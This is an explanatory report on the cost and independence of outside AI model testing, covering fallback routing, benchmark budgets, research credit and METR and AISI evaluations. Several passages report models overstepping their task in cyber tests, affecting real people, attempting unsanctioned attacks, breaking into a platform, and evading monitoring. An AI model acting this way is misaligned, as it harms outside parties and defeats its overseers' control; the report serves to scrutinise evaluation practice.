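The later Fable models keep the restriction, and it remains visible to users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 pass a narrow set of frontier development requests to Claude Opus 5. They also send many biology requests to Opus 5, and requests for offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The consumer apps show a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

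API customers get a refusal unless they turn on fallback, which has a second model answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each refusal normally carries a category, such as "frontier_llm", which harmless machine learning work can trigger. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when the model produces no output, to discourage large-scale probing of the filter. With fallback on, the second model's answer costs extra.

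Testers can still draw wrong conclusions if they don't check these records. After one fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later answers don't contain the usual marker for a switch, although the response still includes the name of the model that produced them. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, records which model gave each answer. Its documentation, *Fallbacks*, warns that a refusal typically scores zero unless the tester has asked the software to report it, which makes it "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The hidden restriction caused the same confusion, but testers can now avoid it.

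Some evaluators include the fallback in the model's name. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a score of 65. "Default" is also Anthropic's name for the setting that lets the company choose the weaker model. Readers can tell from the label that the score may come from more than one model, but to correct for this, they also need the fallback rate for each test.

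Fallback could affect even the Welsh medicines test. Anthropic's biology filter covers much of toxicology, so it might flag questions about overdoses, and it might well flag more of them in English than in Welsh. Suppose Fable 5.2 answers 90% of the English questions and 80% of the Welsh ones correctly, and Opus 5 would score 80% in English. If a fifth of the English questions fall back to Opus 5 and none of the Welsh ones do, the English score drops to 88%, and the gap between the languages shrinks from ten points to eight. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the researcher can leave out the affected questions in both languages and compare the rest.

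## What independent testing costs and who pays

Each exchange in the Welsh medicines test costs about four cents, so most universities could afford to run it. Testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, is much more expensive. Every step is another paid request, which usually includes the work so far. A single task can cost several dollars, and a test large enough to settle a close question can cost tens of thousands.

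### From five dollars to forty thousand

Tests that only involve asking a model questions can be very cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment on emotional language and rule-based decisions in which 16,564 requests to eight mostly small models cost $5.35 in total. Testing a more expensive model can also be cheap. For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers spent $138.76 on more than 43,000 short requests, mostly to Claude Opus 4.8.

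The best public figures on the cost of testing agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks under the same conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 attempts at tasks by agents built on nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the total at about $46,000 after the project added more results. That covered 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark, at about $190 per run. The table gives the API fees for the seven benchmarks that Ndzomga breaks down.

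| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Web browsing | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | Programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CoreBench Hard | Programming | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO | Programming | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

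The median costs for these seven benchmarks add up to $790, and Ndzomga gives roughly $800 as the cost of testing one agent on the whole set. (The paper counts eight benchmarks at that point, but these seven account for the sum.) The most expensive runs add up to $7,630. In most of these runs, the agent attempted each task only once, so the results provide little information about how much its performance varies.

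The price per token is a poor predictor of what a test will cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from June 2026 for one software agent running on different models. Running the agent through GAIA once cost $1,305 with a Claude 5 model and $122 with GPT-5.5, but SWE-bench Verified cost about the same with both ($715 and $760). Published costs can also be unreliable. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) compared costs reported on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with standardised estimates based on token counts and found they differed by a factor of up to 11.7.

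Most of these figures cover only the final run. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, estimates that a project's total API bill is five to 20 times the cost of a single pass, because researchers also pay for development and validation. At that rate, the Welsh test, at $176 per pass, would cost $880 to $3,520. Building a new benchmark can cost more than using one. The API bill for developing *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, was $11,364. None of these figures includes wages.

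### The bill for Claude Fable 5.2

Artificial Analysis runs each major model through its Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at an average of $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models it ranks by cost. Fable generated 275 million output tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 73 million for similar models.

The company's page on the model doesn't give a total cost for the run, but its other figures imply a minimum of about $15,500. The 275 million tokens of output cost $11,000 at $40 per million. The model also read 28.3 billion tokens of input. Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for input that Anthropic has already stored, which lowers the price from $8 to $0.16 per million. If all the input had qualified, it would have cost about $4,500. New text doesn't get the discount, so the run probably cost a good deal more than the minimum.

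The $26.54 average cost per task is weighted, so multiplying it by the 5,156 tasks listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives an incorrect total of $137,000. Short factual questions make up 3,000 of the tasks and 15% of the index, while 91 long office assignments make up another 15%. If, for example, the questions cost 10 cents each and the assignments $100, a simple average over all the tasks in both groups would be about $3, but giving the groups equal weight would make it $50. The $26.54 is therefore closer to the price of a demanding agent task than to that of a typical question.

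That figure also can't be compared with the company's earlier ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task, but it then divided the total cost by the number of tasks in an older set of tests. The Decoder reported a total of $9,940 for Fable 5 in June, exactly twice the $4,970 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's token prices were also exactly twice as high, so the larger figure may be an estimate. Artificial Analysis did report that one part of that run, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions), cost about $2,200, more than with any model it had tested before.

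### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the best models are bigger and reason for longer. For example, if the price of a token falls to a tenth but the newest model uses 100 times as many, the bill is ten times higher.

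The evidence is weaker for programming, where Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points and couldn't rule out that prices had stayed the same or risen. Across all the models in their data, not just the best, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. In an older comparison that fits this pattern, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 ordinary ones, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is about $433 per reasoning model and less than $30 per ordinary one.

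Waiting for a cheaper model, as a company might suggest, helps testers who want to know what AI can do for a given price. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5's score about six weeks after Fable's release, at a 26% lower cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. But waiting doesn't help someone who suspects a fault in Fable 5, because Opus 5 is a different model and may fail at different things.

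### Free credit

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free API credit, normally up to $1,000. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* covers topics such as fairness, misuse and alignment, and especially invites applications from early-career researchers and people with little funding. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to people at research organisations and nonprofits that do research. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credit, so someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months. For comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months. The credit expires after a year, and researchers who move to another university have to apply again.

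Anthropic reviews applications every month and favours AI safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't explain its rejections. It rarely gives more than $1,000.

Both companies hold participants to their usage policies, so the credit doesn't include permission to test safeguards. Anthropic suggests that people who study jailbreaks apply to its bug bounty instead. If they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, that employee can also request an exemption for them. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that connections seemed to help at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic makes them an official route.

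AI companies give far more to scientists who use AI than to researchers who test it. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credit per scientific project, as well as 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises free access for 100,000 researchers, as part of a commitment to outside science worth more than $250 million through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* compares each place to a $200-a-month subscription, or $2,400 a year. Axios notes that OpenAI designed the programme for science and mathematics rather than for people who study AI. Computer scientists can apply, but a ChatGPT account is a poor substitute for API credit in a large automated test.

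The difference doesn't prove that the companies want to avoid scrutiny, because scientific projects can need enormous amounts of computing, and a discovery made with a company's model benefits the public as well as the company. Many evaluations cost only a few hundred dollars, but some need as much computing as a scientific project, and neither company's programme for studying AI normally offers more than $1,000.

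Larger grants can also come with conditions. Anthropic's *AI for Science Program Official Rules* allow the company to train its models on everything researchers send and receive using the credit. If an evaluator accepted that condition, later models might learn the test questions. Anthropic's page on the safety programme lists no such condition.

### What $1,000 buys

At $26.54 per task, a researcher with $1,000 can test Fable 5.2 on 37 tasks. If the model succeeds at 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 76% to 96%. The researcher could say that the model usually succeeds, but not whether it fails one time in five or one time in 20.

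Comparing two similar models takes many more tasks. Suppose one model's true success rate is 90% and the other's is 87%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good models. If each model gets its own set of independent tasks, the number needed per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

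where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131)/0.0009, or about 1,770 tasks. At $26.54 each, they would cost roughly $47,000 per model. Running the same 37 tasks 48 times wouldn't do instead, because the result would still depend on which 37 tasks the researcher happened to choose.

The number falls if both models attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, and neither kind helps to separate the two. Only the tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails are informative. If *d* is the share of such tasks, the number needed is

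*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The saving depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. If they succeed and fail independently, *d* is about 20% and the researcher saves nothing. If one model succeeds alone on 6% of tasks and the other on 3%, *d* is 9% and the number falls by more than half.

| Comparison | Tasks per model | Cost per model at $26.54 per task |
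|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, separate tasks | 59 | $1,600 |
| 90% and 87%, separate tasks | 1,770 | $47,000 |
| 90% and 87%, same tasks, *d* = 9% | 780 | $21,000 |
| 90% and 87%, same tasks, *d* = 5% | 430 | $11,000 |

Pairing can also save money in another way. Kapoor and colleagues published the complete logs of their tests, so someone with a new agent could run it on the same tasks and compare the results with those logs, paying only for the new agent's runs. This works only if nothing else about the test has changed.

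These sums apply to long agent tasks. At the Welsh test's price of 4.4 cents per exchange, 1,770 questions would cost $78. Large differences are also much cheaper to detect than small ones, and a serious weakness often produces a large difference. The problem is worst for the close comparisons that leaderboards depend on. Srinivasan looked at agents that a buyer would pay more for to get better results, and compared each with the next cheaper one on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 cases, the data couldn't establish that the more expensive agent was better.

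### What researchers leave out

Some researchers say that cost limited their tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents that search the web find the answers to test questions there. They ran a cheap open agent on 6,803 medical questions, but gave the commercial agents only 200 questions in total, because testing them on all 6,803 would have been "prohibitively expensive". Google's Gemini Deep Research accounted for $200 of the project's $858, or $1 to $2 per question depending on how one counts repeated runs. At that rate, running it on the full set would have cost between $7,000 and $14,000.

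The small sample was still enough to find a serious problem. On 60 of 100 questions from one medical benchmark, Gemini visited web pages that contained both the question and its answer. The researchers could work out whether the open agent did this as often on the other benchmarks, but they couldn't do the same for Gemini. They relied on the open agent partly because of cost and partly because it reveals every search it makes, while the commercial agents reveal much less.

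Other researchers have saved money in similar ways. *SPINE* set a 100-question limit, and Churilov tested GPT-5.4-mini at a low reasoning setting. A lower reasoning setting can change the score. Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at its highest, using 143.7 million. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Raising the budget helped most when a model's tokens were so expensive that a small budget bought very few, and one model gained 43.4 points. A developer could fairly object if an outsider tested its model on the $1 budget and blamed the failures on the model.

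Cost may also stop people from testing at all, but the evidence for this is much thinner. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* points out that every additional model adds to the bill, so researchers have a reason to compare fewer models and may miss the best one. Ndzomga warns that high costs shut out small laboratories, as do Gundlach and colleagues. These are reasonable inferences from the prices, but none of the three papers counts the tests that researchers abandoned. Longpre and colleagues linked the heavy use of Meta's Llama models in safety research to the fear of losing an account. Cost may also help explain it, but a count of Llama papers can't separate the two motives.

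### Cheaper tests

The simplest way to save money is to accept slower answers. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for requests that they can process later in a batch, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used this discount for most of its work on hidden biases. One model used to prepare the data still cost $1,247, more than a typical grant of credit. Batches suit lists of questions better than agents, which need each answer before they can take the next step.

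Storing every answer also saves money. *Information Limits* had to replace a computer halfway through its experiment and replayed the finished work from its records at no cost.

A tester can also run fewer tasks. Ndzomga recommends using only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share *p* of agents solves a task, its ability to distinguish agents is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the agents' ranking. In the hardest check, which used agents built on unfamiliar software, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The agents' actual scores were much harder to predict from the smaller sets.

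Shi and colleagues shorten the tasks instead. Their software monitors an agent at work and stops it once success or failure seems nearly certain, based on how earlier agents behaved. It saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed the average agent's score by only one or two percentage points.

Srinivasan's cheapest method, successive halving, is for choosing among several agents. The tester gives all of them a few tasks, drops the worse half, and spends more on the rest. On SWE-bench, this met Srinivasan's standard for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task, though Srinivasan assumed that the tester knew in advance what each task would cost.

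These methods are better for deciding which agent to buy than for finding weaknesses. A filter based on past results drops the tasks that nearly every earlier agent solved, so a tester would miss a new model's failure on one of them. Software that stops a run early could miss late failures like those reported in *SPINE*. Testers still have to pay for many complete runs to find rare or late failures.

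Researchers can also save money by doing preliminary work on open-weight models. The Decoder reports that in one business index, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 per task, while Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 and scored 12 points higher. A researcher can use the cheaper model to debug a test, estimate *d* and find the most revealing questions, then spend the remaining budget on the expensive one. If the research question is about Claude, the researcher still has to pay to test Claude.

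### Who can afford to be independent

High costs favour testers with money, some of whom have dealings with the developers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise of private companies such as Artificial Analysis to the cost of benchmarking. They consider these companies valuable but note that they share only part of their data. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate both Fable 5 and Opus 5 before release. Its announcements don't mention payment, but early access let it publish detailed results on the day Fable 5 came out. It has also published results unflattering to Anthropic, including Fable 5.2's place at the bottom of its cost ranking. Still, a company that depends on early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers who grant it, as a bond-rating agency does with bond issuers.

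Free credit creates a milder version of this problem. The developer chooses which topics and researchers to support, and OpenAI asks researchers who want a second grant to describe their progress. A researcher who hopes for more credit might soften a harsh finding or choose a safer topic, though none of the programmes' rules require this and $1,000 is a small incentive to do it. The bigger risk may be that some research never gets funded, since an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can't tell whether the proposal was weak or Anthropic didn't want the research done.

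A company could reduce this risk by giving the credit to a university or foundation and letting it choose the projects. This would cost the company no more than its present programme, and probably less than the credit's face value, because the company pays less for computing than it charges customers. But the company would lose control over which topics it supports, and it might reasonably want some say in how people use free access to a powerful model.

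Developers could also make outside testing cheaper by publishing their own results task by task. If a developer published results for 1,770 tasks, a researcher with $1,000 could rerun 37 of them, chosen at random. If a tenth of the published results were invented, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Recognising an invented result would be harder, because honest results can also vary between runs, so the developer would have to publish several attempts at each task.

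## Testing by evaluators with special access

A few independent evaluators have access that API credit can't buy, such as to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal records. They have published the most direct evidence of how a company's private knowledge differs from its public documents. Relying on this access makes them somewhat less independent, because the developer decides whether to invite them back.

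Most of that evidence comes from the American nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Who sets the terms

Developers usually choose their evaluators and negotiate each contract separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can influence what an evaluator tests, when it tests, and how much of the results is published. METR publishes the main terms of its work, so outsiders can see how those terms changed over about a year.

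For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, which customers mostly see only as summaries.

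Two more publications followed in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of a report Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For that assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

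| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control | Removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Block publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing and prompted minor changes |
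| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the right to block the review but removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the assessment for which it had given METR much more access. An evaluator who has read only one report knows few of the company's secrets, so the company has little to redact. The right to redact therefore matters more when evaluators have deeper access.

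Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is much better than omitting evidence without saying so, but outsiders can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that under the new terms Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish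 everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models, as of 15 July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. In support, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage from most of any remaining misalignment.

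The three METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of this report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might carry over to later models.

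Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism explains much of the first, because passed tests are weak evidence of safety until somebody shows that a dangerous model would have failed them. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If safe models pass the company's tests 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass 70% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 16%. If dangerous models passed just 5% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 1%.

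Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the examples out. An account of how a model evaded the monitoring could teach someone else, or a later model, to do the same. But a company that withholds such accounts for security will tend to withhold its worst news, so the public version will look too reassuring even if nobody intended that. METR could tell readers that material was missing and in which direction this skewed the public version, but it couldn't show them by how much.

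The public report did include some embarrassing material. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on it, has headings about direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. So the withheld examples aren't evidence that Anthropic hides everything embarrassing.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning in an earlier risk report, from February 2026. In its review, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence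 alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR published its original review of the February report alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic got wrong in the report before METR reviewed it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

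In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

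Using the private version's numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Grossman's sceptical apple buyer might have guessed that "not yet 2" meant nearly 2, but most readers don't read safety reports that sceptically. The usual reasons for secrecy are also weak here, because it's hard to see how knowing the estimate was roughly two would help a rival build a better model.

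METR based its own estimate on a different measurement, the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. It estimated that this rate was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

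### Testing with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, AISI published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

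| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs may still fail sometimes. But if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

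The test conditions matter as much as the scores. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the team had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't mean a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at least suggest that the network wasn't easy to hack.

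An API customer running the same test would mostly have measured OpenAI's filters. That result would also be useful, because it is closer to what a criminal with an ordinary account would face. But filters can fail and thieves can steal a model's weights, and testing without safeguards shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

In this case, the outside test supported the developer's disclosure. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability covers, among other things, models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the forthcoming Astra. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI found that its own test results supported the rating for both Astra models. Customers who doubted the claim or suspected OpenAI of boasting now have a second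 opinion from an organisation that doesn't sell the model.

Testing a model without safeguards is dangerous. In an earlier AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report. If even a government institute can lose control of a test, companies have reason to be selective about who gets such a model.

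The AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI simulated the entire scenario, including the results of the model's actions. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside the scope of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The simulation kept these attacks from harming anyone outside the test, but a model that notices it's in a simulation may not behave as it would on a real network.

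### A few days and a shared endpoint

Evaluators who test models before release describe more limited access than the phrase "special access" suggests. In July 2026, some of them described their conditions for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one rate-limited endpoint with other testers and quickly reached its limit. Larger tests were also becoming too expensive to build and run.

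Special access can give evaluators a more interesting model but limit how thoroughly they can test it. Suppose six groups have four days to share an endpoint that accepts 60 requests a minute. Working day and night, each group can send 57,600 requests. The 4,000 questions of the Welsh medicines test would take less than seven hours. But if an agent needs 500 requests per task, each group could test it on only 115 tasks, far fewer than the 1,770 needed to separate a 90% success rate from 87%.

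AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before its release. The 12 runs of about 15 hours each would have taken more than a week in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. An evaluator with a share of one endpoint might not have managed that. AISI also had the Zero Energy test ready when the model arrived, whereas a group that still had to design a suitable test would have had nothing to run. AISI published results about two weeks after the model went on sale.

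Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, linked the short testing windows and limited access to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator could do that without falsifying results, for example by not complaining about a three-day window or by testing what the company would like to know.

Companies also face time pressure, because each week of testing delays a product while rivals release theirs. A model may keep changing until shortly before launch, so evaluators who test early might be testing a version nobody will use. Companies could still let evaluators prepare on earlier versions and reserve the last few days before launch to check whether the results had changed.

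Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. OpenAI's models had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, so the worry was not just theoretical. Earlier access would also give evaluators more time, but it would show them more of how the company trains its models.

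### Models that nobody can buy

The public can try a released model after the evaluators have finished, but not a model that a company restricts or never sells. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model with similar hacking ability. It later opened Mythos 5.2 to approved applicants, while everyone else can test only Fable.

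Even approved customers couldn't use Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on it in August, after Anthropic described it in the risk report. On 15 July it was the company's most capable model, slightly better than Mythos 5 overall but worse in some areas, and Anthropic used it only internally.

Keeping a powerful model off the market can be responsible, and Anthropic told the public that Model 2 existed when few people would otherwise have known. But commercial pressure for disclosure is unreliable for products on sale and hardly exists for models that aren't. Customers can't refuse to buy an internal model because its documentation is thin, and outsiders can't find errors in that documentation by trying the model.

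For these models, almost everything the public knows comes from the developer, from evaluators the developer gave access to, or from staff who talk to journalists. This makes METR's pilot with four companies important. It covered how companies use AI agents internally, including whether an agent would have the means, motive and opportunity to act against the company.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

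An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if it handles the scores properly. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch only then disclosed, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

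In January 2025, it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. A company with such access could train its model on the answers or, less dishonestly, use the problems to decide which version of the model to release.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied publicly that the organisation had made a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's announcement, and Besiroglu thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen, to check the results independently.

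No public evidence shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had announced its result for a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The damage was that readers in December thought the score came from an independent test. If they had known who paid for the test and who had the answers, they could have waited for Epoch's own result.

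The contract's secrecy did more harm than the payment. The benchmark needed outside money because hundreds of original problems by professional mathematicians are expensive, but Epoch could have taken the same money while announcing it publicly on the first day and keeping the solutions from OpenAI.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's criteria for its evaluators are expertise and independence. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is harder to achieve, since METR's team works in Anthropic's offices and uses its equipment and tokens. That seems hard to avoid if the evaluators are to see what employees see.

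*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the standards for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated, METR might have to withdraw.

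Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR published its harshest judgements of Anthropic. METR then called the company's main safety argument far from adequate and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. Those publications count against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic, but they don't address the charge that it lacks authority over the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR could respond only by saying so publicly.

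The staffing point is also fair. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, spread over interviews, benchmarks, computing records and a long private report. Six people will get more done, but Anthropic's staff will still choose most of what gets written down for them to read.

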